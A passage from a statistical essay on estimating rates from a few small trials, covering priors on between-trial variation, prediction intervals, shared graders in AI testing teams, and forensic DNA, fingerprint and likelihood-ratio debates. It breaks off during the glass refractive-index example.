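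Gelman then keeps only the first three schools. The uniform prior now gives a posterior with an extremely long tail, including values of tau far too high to be believable. The reason is that the probability of the data falls slowly as tau grows, in proportion to 1/τ² for three schools. Doubling a very high cut-off therefore only halves the posterior probability beyond it. For two schools, the probability falls as 1/τ, the area under the tail is infinite, and no posterior distribution exists. (A rate's tau cannot exceed 50 points, but many models use log-odds, which have no such limit.)

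With two schools, the uniform prior in effect makes tau infinite and leaves each school with a separate estimate. Gelman grants that this is reasonable in a way, since classical theory also gives no general reason to partially pool fewer than three groups. But he finds it awkward to rule out pooling before seeing any data.

For three schools, he uses a *half-Cauchy* prior, which is highest at zero and falls gradually. He sets its scale at 25 points, a little above the variation he expects. This prior barely changes the posterior where the data support it, but removes much of the unrealistic tail. For large τ, the posterior density now falls as 1/τ⁴, so doubling a high cut-off divides the probability above it by about eight.

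The data can never rule out a tau of zero, because trials with a common rate can still give different results. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of tau puts infinite weight near zero, so it also leaves no proper posterior.

Gelman recommends a uniform prior as a starting point when there are at least five groups, and a more restrictive prior when there are fewer. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), favours a *half-normal* prior, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which has a much lighter tail than a half-Cauchy. For analysts who want a single estimate of tau, the post mentions priors that prevent that estimate from being exactly zero.

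### Weakly informative priors

Gelman calls a prior *weakly informative* if it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. It should exclude absurd values of tau and otherwise have little effect on the estimate. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives practical advice on choosing one, with examples of two to five studies.

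They suggest asking what a given tau would mean for the trials. Two extreme cases help when the scale has fixed ends. If teams' rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tau would be 29 points. If half the teams had a rate of 0% and half a rate of 100%, tau would be 50 points. On this kind of scale, a tau that isn't well below 25 points, like the three teams' estimate of 24, is a reason to doubt the bell-curve model and consider another scale, such as log-odds.

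In their example with two studies, children received a liver transplant with or without an additional drug to prevent rejection. In the first study, 14 of 61 treated patients and 15 of 20 controls had an acute rejection. In the second, the counts were 4 of 36 and 11 of 36. On the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, these results are compatible with any tau from zero to 10 or even 20. Even a tau of 1 means that the odds ratios of two randomly chosen studies typically differ by a factor of 2.6.

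Röver and colleagues use a half-normal prior for tau with a scale of 0.5, which makes values above 1 unlikely. The posterior for tau is almost identical to the prior, so the two studies provided almost no information about the variation between trials. They could still conclude that the drug reduces rejection, because the direction of the effect did not depend on knowing tau precisely. They estimate that the drug cuts the odds of rejection to 16% of what they would otherwise be, with an interval from roughly 5% to 50%.

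### Predicting a new trial

A good estimate of the average is not enough to predict the result of a new trial. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, compare eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with 80 invented trials. The real trials had an estimated tau of zero. The invented trials' results differed greatly, but there were enough of them to give the same average and standard error as the real trials. An interval for the average would therefore be the same for both sets, although a doctor reading the invented trials should expect the treatment to work much better in some places than in others.

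A *prediction interval* is a range for the true rate of a new, comparable trial. It allows for tau as well as for the uncertainty in the average. Higgins and colleagues proposed

μ̂ ± t √(τ̂² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the estimated average, SE is its standard error and t comes from Student's distribution with M − 2 degrees of freedom. As M grows, SE shrinks towards zero, but τ does not.

A company that will hire many teams and cares about their average success needs the interval for the average, while someone who wants to know what one further team might achieve needs the prediction interval. Most readers of a safety test probably need the prediction interval, because the next user may differ from the average tester.

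For the three teams, the formula gives an interval too wide to be useful, from −341% to 381%, because t is 12.7 with one degree of freedom. With two teams, no degrees of freedom are left and the interval can't be calculated. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t distribution here an ad hoc modification. The R package metafor uses 1.96 instead of t by default, which would give −36% to 76% but ignores the uncertainty in tau.

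Mátrai and colleagues used simulations to test every non-Bayesian prediction interval they could find, on meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. The 2009 interval does not reach its stated coverage when studies are few. A newer method, which simulates the uncertainty in tau, can reach it with as few as three studies, but only on average across many meta-analyses. Most of its intervals contain nearly all the true effects, while a few contain far fewer. For example, if nine intervals in ten covered everything and the tenth covered half, the average would be 95%. So a reader with one published 95% interval cannot assume that 95% of new trials will fall inside it.

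A Bayesian prediction interval can be more useful. Röver and colleagues analyse four trials in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in which 9 of 63, 18 of 121, 7 of 123 and 6 of 56 placebo patients went into remission. Complete pooling gives 40 of 363, or 11%, with a Wilson interval of 8% to 15%. Using a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 on the log-odds scale, they predict that a new trial's rate will be between 3% and 34%. They calculate that the 363 patients provide only as much information about the new trial's rate as about 21 patients would.

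Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on questions that come in related groups. For each simulated benchmark, they drew an overall rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and a number d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They then drew each group's rate from a Beta distribution whose parameters add up to d, so a small d makes the groups' rates very different. At the median d of about 0.7 and an overall rate of 20%, tau is about 31 percentage points.

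Of the methods they compared, only the Bayesian model with separate group rates reached its stated coverage at every sample size. The ordinary error bar, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals and the clustered standard error that Miller recommends all failed with small samples. As in their simpler simulation, the Bayesian model had an advantage because its priors matched the distributions used to generate the data. The experiment is good evidence against ignoring groups, but it can't show that an analyst with three real teams would choose the right prior for tau.

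### Shared task files, scaffolds and graders

All of these methods assume independent trials, but teams that test AI may use the same task files, *scaffold* (the software that gives the model tools and lets it take several steps) or grading program.

Team i's measured rate is μ + g + eᵢ, where μ is the true rate, g is an error common to all the teams and eᵢ is an error specific to team i. Subtracting one team's rate from another's removes g, so the differences between teams contain no information about it, however many attempts the teams make. For example, if a shared grader rejects half of all correct solutions, every team's rate is half what it should be, yet the teams may agree perfectly.

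Positive correlation between results makes the true variance of their average larger than it would be if they were independent, as Longjohn and colleagues show for scores averaged over several tasks. With three teams, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of results doubles the variance of the three-team average. It also makes the results more alike, which halves the expected sample variance. An analyst who calculates the standard error from the spread of the results will therefore get about half the correct figure.

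When teams share only part of their setup, the cause of a difference in their rates can be unclear. If teams A and B use one scaffold and Team C uses another, C's higher rate could come from its scaffold or its staff. No statistical model can separate the two explanations using these counts, though a prior can make the analysis appear to do so. It could help for Team C to run the other scaffold, or for someone to regrade a sample of the shared grader's decisions by hand. Either would probably be more informative than another thousand attempts with the original setup.

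Publication bias can also distort the results. Röver and colleagues warn that it is hard to detect in a handful of studies, so evidence of it may have to come from outside the data. If a fourth team saw no successes and never published, readers could not tell from the other three counts.

### What to report, and whether the prior decides the answer

A useful report on several small trials gives each trial's raw counts, its conditions, and anything it shared with the other trials. It also states the model and priors, and how the results change under other reasonable priors.

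The table below shows such an analysis for the three teams, using the beta-binomial model. For simplicity, the analysis keeps the average rate of all possible teams fixed at 20%, so the table understates the total uncertainty.

| Prior on tau | Median of tau before the data | Median after | Team A's rate | Team C's rate | Chance that a fourth team sees five or more successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
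| Half-normal, scale 5 points | 3 points | 5 points | 17% | 25% | 5% |
| Half-normal, scale 10 points | 7 points | 11 points | 12% | 33% | 9% |
| Uniform from 0 to 40 points | 20 points | 19 points | 7% | 40% | 14% |

The data raise the median under both half-normal priors, but they are too weak to outweigh a firm prior. The three counts are most probable when tau is about 19 points, and they are at least half that probable at every value from about 9 to 29 points. If each team had made 1,000 attempts with the same success shares, the estimates for teams A and C would hardly depend on the prior, but the prediction for a fourth team still would.

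Critics object that the prior then determines the answer, and they are largely right in the fourth team's case. Röver and colleagues accept this. They say that analysts must be willing to stand by the posterior even when the data add little to the prior, and that those who can't justify an informative prior may have to use a more conservative analysis.

Analysts who avoid priors still have to assume something about tau. Complete pooling gives the same estimates as a prior that puts all its probability on tau being zero, and no pooling corresponds to a tau so large that one team's results give no information about another's. Both assumptions are stronger than any in the table, and a reader may not notice them.

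Analysts may try several priors and emphasise the one they like. Röver and colleagues also warn that running many alternative analyses by default can produce inconsistent conclusions. They suggest specifying in advance which analyses to run and what each result would mean. If the uncertainty about tau is real, they prefer to include it in a single, broader prior. Their checks suggest that the prior's scale matters much more than its exact shape, so trying two or three scales may be enough.

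Medical researchers can also base their priors on typical values of tau, which have been estimated from large numbers of published meta-analyses. The German health-technology institute IQWiG was looking into doing the same with its own reports to support a standard prior. Setting a standard prior before anyone sees the results leaves less to argue about afterwards. A team testing a new AI capability will often have no comparable archive. If reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the team should report that the counts don't settle the question, instead of choosing one row of the table.

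## Forensic rates estimated from limited counts

Forensic scientists also estimate rates from limited counts, and courts rely on the results. One such rate is the *match probability*, the probability that a person other than the source of a trace would show the same characteristics. Another is how often examiners declare a match between traces from different people. Debate about both rates has focused on sampling error, but differences between populations or between studies are often larger.

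### How laboratories calculate a DNA match probability

A forensic DNA profile records which variants, or *alleles*, a person has at several places in the genome. At each place, or *locus*, people inherit one allele from each parent. A laboratory estimates how common each allele is by counting it in a database of perhaps a few hundred people. If alleles A and B have frequencies p and q, the probability that a person has two copies of A is p². The probability of one A and one B is 2pq, because either parent could have supplied the A.

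The laboratory then multiplies the results for all the loci. The US National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) gives an example with three loci:

(2 × 0.1 × 0.2) × (2 × 0.3 × 0.1) × 0.2² = 0.000096,

or about 1 in 10,400. With enough loci, this *product rule* can give a figure of one in a billion from a database of 500 people. Counting whole profiles can't do that, since a profile that is absent from a sample of 100 people could still have a frequency of 3%. In one Manhattan murder investigation, the reported frequencies ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion, depending on the method.

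The allele frequencies are estimated from samples, so they have sampling errors. The product rule also assumes that the alleles are independent, which is false if the population contains groups with different allele frequencies. Someone who has one allele that is common in a group probably belongs to that group, and so is more likely to have the group's other common alleles. For example, if an allele has a frequency of 1% overall but 20% in one group, the product rule gives two copies of it a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the probability in that group is 1 in 25.

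Standard checks can easily miss such groups. In another of the 1992 report's examples, one allele has a frequency of 50% in nine tenths of the population and 90% in the remaining tenth. Detecting the difference would take a sample of nearly 1,200 people from the mixed population, but only 22 if the two groups were sampled separately.

### The ceiling principle and its rejection

In 1992, population geneticists disagreed about how much these groups mattered in practice. The National Research Council assumed that they might, and proposed a deliberately cautious rule, the *ceiling principle*. Laboratories would sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 fairly uniform populations. For each allele, they would use the highest frequency found in any of these populations, or 5% if that was higher, then multiply as before.

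Until those samples existed, laboratories were to use the 95% upper confidence limit for each allele in each of at least three major racial groups, and take the highest limit or 10%, whichever was larger. In the report's example, a profile at two loci has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 644, and adding two similar loci makes it about 1 in 414,000. The rule gives the same frequency for a profile whatever the suspect's ancestry. The committee thought the lost precision would matter little, since a laboratory could usually test more loci.

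The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) abandoned the rule. By then there were much more data on different groups, and the new committee agreed with critics that the 10% minimum was arbitrary. It also accepted that an upper limit for one allele is legitimate but that multiplying several such limits is not. Suppose a profile has eight alleles, each with a frequency known to within a standard error of about 20%. Multiplying the eight upper limits gives a match probability about 14 times the best estimate, but all eight frequencies are very unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. A proper upper limit for the product is only about 2.5 times the best estimate.

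The 1996 report recommends calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the product becomes a sum and the variances of the loci add. For a database of N people, and so 2N alleles, the variance of the logarithm of one allele's estimated frequency p is about (1 − p)/(2Np). In the report's example, the estimated match probability is 1 in 31 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 60 million to 1 in 17 million. With a database a quarter of the size, the interval would run from 1 in 114 million to 1 in 9 million.

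These intervals account only for the limited size of the database. To gauge other errors, the National Research Council compared the same profiles' estimated frequencies in different databases, such as those for black Americans nationally and in Georgia, or for white Americans and Danes. Within a racial group, the estimates were almost always within a factor of 10 of each other. Between white and black Americans, a few differed by a factor of 100 or more. The sampling interval in the example extends by a factor of only 1.9 in each direction, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. The council adds that even a large relative error in a very small probability is unlikely to change the conclusion.

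### The probability of a second match

The product rule estimates how common a profile is. In *DNA profile match probability calculation* (1994), Balding and Nichols proposed instead calculating the probability that another person has the profile, given that the suspect has it. They argued that ignoring shared ancestry is consistently unfair to innocent suspects, though the effect is usually small. They also criticised the ceiling principle as ad hoc and too conservative.

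Let p now be the unknown share of people in the relevant population who have the whole profile. Before anyone tests the suspect, the probability that he has it is the average of p over its possible values, written E[p]. If he is innocent, and unrelated to the culprit except through membership of the same population, the probability that they both have it is E[p²]. The probability that the culprit has the profile, given that the suspect does, is therefore

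E[p²]/E[p] = E[p] + Var(p)/E[p].

The last term is zero only if p is known exactly, so uncertainty about the rate always raises the match probability. By the same rule, one success raises the estimate of a success rate. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 9 in a million. The average is 5 in a million, but the match probability is 8.2 in a million, because finding the profile in the suspect makes the higher rate nine times as probable as the lower one.

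Forensic scientists apply this reasoning to each locus. They describe the variation between subpopulations with a number θ, defined so that an allele's frequency has a variance of θp(1 − p) across subpopulations, where p is its average frequency. If θ is 0.01, the frequency of an allele that averages 10% has a standard deviation (τ) of 3 percentage points.

If the subpopulations' frequencies follow a Beta distribution, and m of the n alleles seen so far are of type A, the probability that the next allele is also A is

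[mθ + (1 − θ)p]/[1 + (n − 1)θ].

A suspect with alleles A and B supplies one of each. Applying the formula twice, and doubling because the alleles can come in either order, gives the probability that another person in the same subpopulation has A and B:

2[θ + (1 − θ)p][θ + (1 − θ)q]/[(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)].

If θ is zero, this is 2pq again. The table shows the match probability for four loci, each with two different alleles of the same frequency.

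| Frequency of each allele | Product rule | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5% | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 450 million | 1 in 62 million |
| 1% | 1 in 625 trillion | 1 in 2.9 trillion | 1 in 14 billion |

The correction matters most for rare alleles, because an allele that is rare on average may still be fairly common in the suspect's own subpopulation. The National Research Council accepted these formulas when there is good reason to think the suspect and the source of the trace come from the same subpopulation. It reported that θ is usually below 0.01. As with τ, nobody can estimate θ from one population, however large the sample.

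Close relatives are a more serious problem than distant ancestry. According to the 1992 report, two siblings match at four loci about 1% of the time if two random alleles match 10% of the time. No plausible value of θ accounts for that case, so a court needs to know separately whether a brother could have left the trace.

### A Y-chromosome profile seen in none of 1,000 men

The product rule doesn't work for the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son almost unchanged. Its loci are inherited together, so a laboratory has to treat the whole profile, or *haplotype*, as one characteristic. A crime-scene haplotype is often missing from the database.

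Suppose a suspect's Y-chromosome profile matches the one from a crime scene, and none of the 1,000 men in the database has it. A simple way to estimate the profile's frequency is to add the crime-scene profile to the database, which gives 1 in 1,001. Another option is to report an upper limit on the frequency. The formula for trials with no successes gives a one-sided 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 1 in 334.

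*Fundamental problem of forensic mathematics* (Brenner, 2010) argues that the evidence is usually much stronger than either number indicates, because neither reflects how varied the other profiles are. If all but a few of the 1,000 men have a profile that nobody else in the database shares, another man's profile will probably be new as well. He is therefore unlikely to match anyone in the database, let alone one particular man.

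Let n be the size of the database with the crime-scene profile added, and let κ (kappa) be the share of profiles in it that occur exactly once. Brenner uses three steps to calculate the chance that an innocent man matches the crime-scene profile.

1. The man's profile matches something in the enlarged database. Since about κ of new profiles match nothing, this has a probability of about 1 − κ.
2. It matches one of the profiles that occur once, rather than one that occurs repeatedly. Brenner takes the probability of this to be about κ, their share of the database.
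3. Of those κn profiles, it matches the one from the crime scene, which has a probability of 1/(κn).

Multiplying the three factors gives (1 − κ)/n. If 901 of the 1,001 profiles occur once, the match probability is about 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the simple count estimate and a thirtieth of the upper bound.

One of Brenner's real databases has 1,242 Caucasian men tested at 11 loci, and another has 1,272 tested at 17. The simple count gives nearly the same rate for both, about 1 in 1,250, although a match at 17 loci is clearly stronger evidence. Brenner's formula gives about 1 in 2,800 for the first database and 1 in 13,000 for the second.

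He also objects in principle to estimating the profile's frequency. He argues that two unseen profiles with the same data have the same match probability, even though their frequencies may differ. An earlier note on his website DNA-VIEW, *Y-chromosomal and Mitochondrial Haplotypes* (2003), calls adding confidence intervals to the counting rule "obviously unnecessary". Brenner (2014) says that for Y-chromosome profiles, a model of how the population evolved matters much more than population frequency.

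E[p²]/E[p] gives the simple count of 1 in 1,001 if the prior adds nothing to the database, and Brenner's figure if the prior adds about 9,000 imaginary men without the profile. Brenner sets the size of that prior from how often the other profiles repeat, so his method resembles partial pooling, with profiles in place of teams. A flat prior on the frequency would give 1 in 502, but it is hard to defend when the frequencies of thousands of profiles must add up to 100%.

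Statisticians who treat the match probability as a quantity to estimate reply that Brenner's answer also has a sampling error, which an expert should report. In the example, the error comes mainly from the 100 profiles that are not unique. If they form 50 pairs, chance variation in the number of pairs gives a rough 95% range from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 14,000. The whole range is far below 1 in 334.

Brenner's second step is also an approximation. He tests it on an artificial population in which every profile is equally common, where the formula slightly overstates the evidence. With 10,000 profiles and a database of 1,000, it gives a match probability of about 1 in 10,500 instead of 1 in 10,000. The formula fails completely if every profile in the enlarged database is unique, since κ is then 1 and it gives a match probability of zero. That nearly happened with a real database of 106 Native American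 men, all with different profiles.

A bigger concern is Brenner's assumption that the database represents the other possible sources and that an innocent suspect is a random member of the same population. A man usually shares his Y-chromosome profile with his father, brothers and sons, and often with more distant male relatives. In a village with a few large families, dozens of men might share a profile that no man in a national database has. Brenner's formula seems the best of the three for a random man from the sampled population, but nobody can calculate from the national counts how common the profile is in the village.

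### Laboratory and examiner errors

A match probability, even a correct one, accounts only for coincidental matches. The 1992 report also discusses laboratory mistakes, such as mixing up samples. In each of two early proficiency tests, one commercial laboratory made one false match in 50 samples. If the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in a million and the laboratory has made one error in 500 tests, the National Research Council would have the jury told both numbers. An innocent suspect's risk of a false match would then come almost entirely from laboratory error, so an interval around the 1 in a million would hardly matter.

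Fingerprint examiners usually judge by eye, so their error rate is the main number available. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. In one study, mock jurors estimated the rate of false fingerprint matches at 1 in 5.5 million.

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), found only two *black-box studies* of fingerprint comparison that were properly designed to measure accuracy. In these studies, examiners compare pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers know, and the researchers record only the examiners' conclusions.

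FBI scientists and collaborators published one of these studies in 2011. They assembled 520 pairs of prints from the same finger and 224 from different people, and 169 examiners each judged 100 pairs. To make the task realistic, the researchers searched 58 million stored fingerprints for close matches to use in the pairs from different people. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again. They made no false matches, even though the researchers retested four of the earlier false matches on the examiners who had made them.

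The Miami-Dade police completed the other study in 2014. They didn't search a large database for similar prints, so the different-source pairs should have been easier to reject. Even so, the examiners made many more false matches. Of the 42 false matches, 35 appeared to be clerical errors, though the researchers could not be certain.

| Study | False matches | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
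| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| FBI, repeat test | 0 of 476 | 0 | 1 in 160 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The counts cover different-source pairs on which examiners reached a definite conclusion. PCAST chose that denominator because fingerprint evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite conclusion. PCAST would tell jurors that there are only two properly designed studies, and that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one and 1 in 18 according to the other. It preferred these upper bounds because it was more worried about underestimating the error rate than overestimating it.

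### Objections to PCAST's bounds

An upper bound depends on the size of a study as well as the examiners' accuracy, as PCAST acknowledged in an addendum. One early study recorded no false matches in 14 comparisons, after its author set aside an apparent clerical error, and its upper bound is 1 in 5. A juror who saw only the bounds would think those examiners did worse than the ones in Miami.

The posterior mean is a better guide than the bounds in a single case. With a flat prior, it is about 1 in 519 for the FBI study and 1 in 23 for the Miami-Dade study. Using the bounds instead less than doubles the apparent error rate, while choosing one study over the other changes it by a factor of more than 20. All of these rates are thousands of times higher than the mock jurors' estimate.

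The bounds treat every decision as independent, but the 3,628 decisions in the FBI study came from only 169 examiners and 224 different-source pairs, so the study's upper bound is probably too low.

The bounds also leave out the variation between studies. Chance can't explain the difference between 6 errors in 3,628 and 42 in 995. Even without the apparent clerical errors, results this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if both studies had the same error rate. Pooling the studies would give a rate of about 1 in 96, which matches neither study. Two trials are also too few to usefully predict the error rate at a third laboratory. PCAST was right to report both results, but a juror could easily take 1 in 18 as the worst case for any laboratory, which the data don't support.

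PCAST refused to drop the apparent clerical errors because, it argued, researchers shouldn't exclude errors after seeing the results. This rule is sound for a validation study, and a clerical error can still send the wrong person to prison. Later checks determine how many such errors would go uncaught in real cases.

The Department of Justice argued that the FBI Laboratory's checks would have revealed an error rate as high as Miami's. It also suggested multiplying the error rates of the first and second examiner, which would turn 1 in 24 into 1 in 576. PCAST replied that the two examiners' errors may not be independent, because a difficult print can mislead both. In many laboratories the second examiner also knows the first one's conclusion. The Miami researchers gave 15 of the false matches to a second examiner, who repeated none of them. This result is encouraging but compatible with a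 second examiner repeating up to 18% of such errors.

Other critics rejected the whole approach. The DFS Scientific Advisory Board, which advises Washington DC's forensic laboratory, called the report scientifically unsound, citing published reviews, and said that PCAST had misapplied statistics and ignored existing data. The objections to the statistics may be fair, but PCAST did ask for studies it had missed. Twenty-six parties responded, and according to the PCAST addendum, the Department of Justice concluded that it had none to add.

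*How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence*, a later article in Judicature, makes the broader claim that the available tests are not a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that US courts have admitted. It also denies that studies have shown a competent DNA examiner's risk of a false match to be below one in a million.

PCAST suggested slipping test samples into ordinary casework without the examiners' knowledge. This would measure a laboratory's own error rate under real conditions, so nobody would have to guess whether its examiners are more like the FBI's or Miami's. But to support an upper bound of 1 in 306, a laboratory would need more than 900 definite conclusions on different-source pairs with no false matches.

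## Whether a forensic likelihood ratio should carry an interval

When a suspect's DNA profile matches a trace, many forensic scientists report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the suspect left the trace divided by the probability of a match if someone else did. A laboratory will almost always find a match if the suspect left the trace, so the ratio is roughly 1 divided by the second probability, called the match probability. A ratio of 10,000 would turn a juror's odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect left the trace into odds of 10 to 1.

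Several statisticians consider it a mistake to put an interval around a forensic likelihood ratio, though one might seem as natural there as around any other estimate, since scientists estimate match probabilities from limited data. *Law, Probability and Risk* and *Science & Justice* each published a debate on the question in 2016, and the argument has continued since.

### Averaging the probability or the ratio

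Suppose a scientist has used all the available data and thinks the match probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If she knew which was correct, she would report a likelihood ratio of 10,000 or 100, respectively. Averaging the two match probabilities gives 0.00505, which corresponds to a ratio of 198. Averaging the two ratios gives 5,050.

The correct ratio is 198. Its denominator is the probability of a match if someone else left the trace, which is the average of the two match probabilities. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 20,000 cases where someone else left the trace, the half with a match probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce one match and the half with a match probability of 1 in 100 would produce 100, for a total of 101. If the suspects had left the traces, all 20,000 would match, which is 198 times as many. If the true ratio were 5,050, only about four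 innocent suspects would match.

The figure of 5,050 is too high because it weights the two ratios equally, although 100 of the 101 false matches come from cases where the ratio is 100. Weighting each ratio by its share of the false matches gives 1/101 × 10,000 + 100/101 × 100, which is 198 again.

The difference could decide a case. If a juror starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect left the trace, a ratio of 198 raises the probability to about 17%, while 5,050 raises it to 83%. A juror told only that the ratio was between 100 and 10,000 might use 1,000, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and arrive at 50%. An interval is therefore a poor substitute for the averaged number.

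### The argument that an interval is a confusion

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, argue that a scientist should give the court one number with no interval. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which they measure by offering a choice between two lotteries. One pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays 100 with a known chance. A person's probability of rain is the known chance at which she prefers neither lottery. That probability is a single number, so a likelihood ratio, which divides one probability by another, is also a single number.

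They accept that the share of people who have a profile is a real but unknown quantity, and that a scientist can have a distribution over it. Call this share p, and start from a Beta(α, β) prior. If s of the n people in a database have the profile, and the suspect has it too, the probability that another person has it is

(α + s + 1)/(α + β + n + 1).

This is the mean of the posterior for p. Statisticians say that this averaging *integrates out* the parameter. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this mean, and in Taroni and colleagues' view it already accounts for all of the scientist's uncertainty about p. An interval would put a probability on a probability, which could lead to the regress that Savage described.

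Their practical objection is that nobody has explained how a juror should multiply odds by an interval. Some scientists report only the lower end of the interval, to be fair to the defendant. Taroni and colleagues reply that this means choosing an improbable value of p without a good reason.

They do see a use for a distribution of likelihood ratios before a case begins. For example, a laboratory can simulate many pairs of siblings and many pairs of unrelated people, then calculate a ratio for each pair to see how often the method will favor the wrong conclusion. That helps in deciding whether a test is worth running, but in their view it doesn't change the value of the evidence once the result is known.

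The argument about p is sound, and the 198 illustrates it. The claim that an interval is meaningless is weaker. If p is a real quantity, so is 1/p, the ratio the scientist would report if she knew p exactly. A range for 1/p therefore has a clear meaning, much like Howard's "definitive number", but it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by that range. Taroni and colleagues also write that the true value of the likelihood ratio is unknown and that the value they assign to it is uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with their title. In *Reframing the debate*, a second paper from the same year, the same four statisticians (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2016) instead say that no right or true probability exists.

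### How much data lies behind the number

In *Uncertainty and LR*, Sjerps and colleagues (2016) agree that the likelihood ratio is the best way to evaluate forensic evidence, but object that Taroni and colleagues present choices and opinions as facts or logic. They argue that reporting only a single number deprives courts of information they need to judge how reliable the evidence is, so scientists should also address the ratio's uncertainty.

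*On the likelihood of "encapsulating all uncertainty"* (Martire, Edmond and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a single likelihood ratio does not show the size of the sample behind it. The culprit and the suspect both write "colour" in a city where most people write "color". Two experts have the same database, start from a flat prior and use the formula above. Expert A takes the spelling as a sign that the culprit comes from the United Kingdom, and 98 of the 9,997 people in the database come from there. Expert B counts only the 497 people whose writing samples contain the word, and 3 of them use the British spelling. Both experts report a likelihood ratio of exactly 100.

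A hundred more samples then arrive, fifty from British people who write "colour" and fifty from others who write "color". Expert A's ratio falls to 67 and Expert B's to 11.

Intervals would have shown the court that Expert B's ratio was much less certain than Expert A's. Before the new samples, the 95% credible interval for 1/p was roughly 83 to 123 for Expert A and 49 to 306 for Expert B. A juror who had to decide immediately, and who accepted either expert's definition of p, should still have used 100. But a defence lawyer deciding whether to pay for more data would have wanted to know which ratio was likely to change. She could have learned this from the database counts, which would also have shown that the experts were counting different people. Neither an interval nor Expert A's larger sample can show which expert chose the better definition.

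Biedermann and colleagues say that scientists may tell the court that their beliefs rest on limited data, and that a report should explain the basis for its probabilities. A single number with the counts beside it leaves out much less than the number alone. Biedermann and colleagues still see no reason to give an interval. In their terms, a scientist who states two values has made only a partial assertion of probability and has not evaluated the evidence.

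They add that single values are easy to combine, because a juror can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence, allowing for any dependence between them. Dependence matters when the pieces share an unknown rate. In the earlier example, the match probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and the ratio for one trace is 198. If two crime scenes each have a trace with the suspect's profile, the prosecution may say that he left both, and the defence that two other unrelated people did. Multiplying 198 by 198 gives about 39,000. The correct ratio, which someone who knew only the 198 could not work out, is 1 divided by the average of the squared match probability, or about 20,000. It is lower because one chance match raises the probability of another.

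Curran (2016), in *Admitting to uncertainty in the LR*, gives a more practical reason for reporting uncertainty. In principle, a scientist could report a Bayes factor, a ratio in which everything unknown has been integrated out. Curran thinks this may replace reporting uncertainty in future, but says that at present it is possible only in the simplest examples. Until that changes, he considers reporting the uncertainty best practice.

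In the spelling example, suppose Expert B had skipped the integration and treated 3 in 497 as the true share. The ratio would be 166 instead of 100. For Expert A, who has far more data, the same shortcut would give 102. The argument that a likelihood ratio already contains the uncertainty applies only if the scientist has done the integration. A ratio based on a best estimate of p doesn't contain it, so readers need some other indication of how far off the number might be.

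### A ratio for someone else's decision

So far the dispute has been about one unknown quantity within an agreed model. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, question both the model and the right of one person to choose it for another.

Under Bayes's rule, a juror should multiply their own odds by their own likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer criticise the practice of having the juror use the expert's ratio instead. They argue that Bayesian decision theory does not support this substitution because it covers only a person's own decisions. The substitution might still be acceptable, but the expert would have to show that their ratio was close enough to the one the juror would reach after studying all the evidence.

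A juror and a DNA scientist may reach different ratios because they have different alternatives in mind. If the suspect's brother is a plausible culprit, the probability of a match given that someone else left the trace depends on how likely the brother is to have left it, compared with a stranger. Judging that requires knowledge of the whole case, which the juror has heard and the DNA scientist usually hasn't. The ratios may also differ because several statistical models may fit the same data but give different results.

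Lund and Iyer want analysts to show how much the likelihood ratio would change under other assumptions, which a list of the assumptions made doesn't do. They recommend an *assumptions lattice*, a diagram that arranges sets of assumptions from loose at the top to strict at the bottom. The analyst first states a test that a model must pass to count as plausible, then finds the lowest and highest likelihood ratios that plausible models produce under each set of assumptions. These ranges form an *uncertainty pyramid*, which is widest where the assumptions are loosest.

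### The glass example

The main example uses published data on glass. Someone breaks a window during a crime, and a suspect has glass fragments on his clothes. The refractive index, which measures how strongly glass bends light, averages 1.518458 for ten fragments from the window and 1.518472 for five from the suspect. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst must know how much the refractive index varies within one window and between windows.

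Lund and Iyer use 49 fragments from a single window for the variation within windows and 2,269 glass samples for the variation between them. A model is plausible if its cumulative curve, which gives the share of values below each point, stays inside a 95% band around the data. The band allows the share to be off by about 3 percentage points with 2,269 samples, but by about 19 points with 49 fragments.

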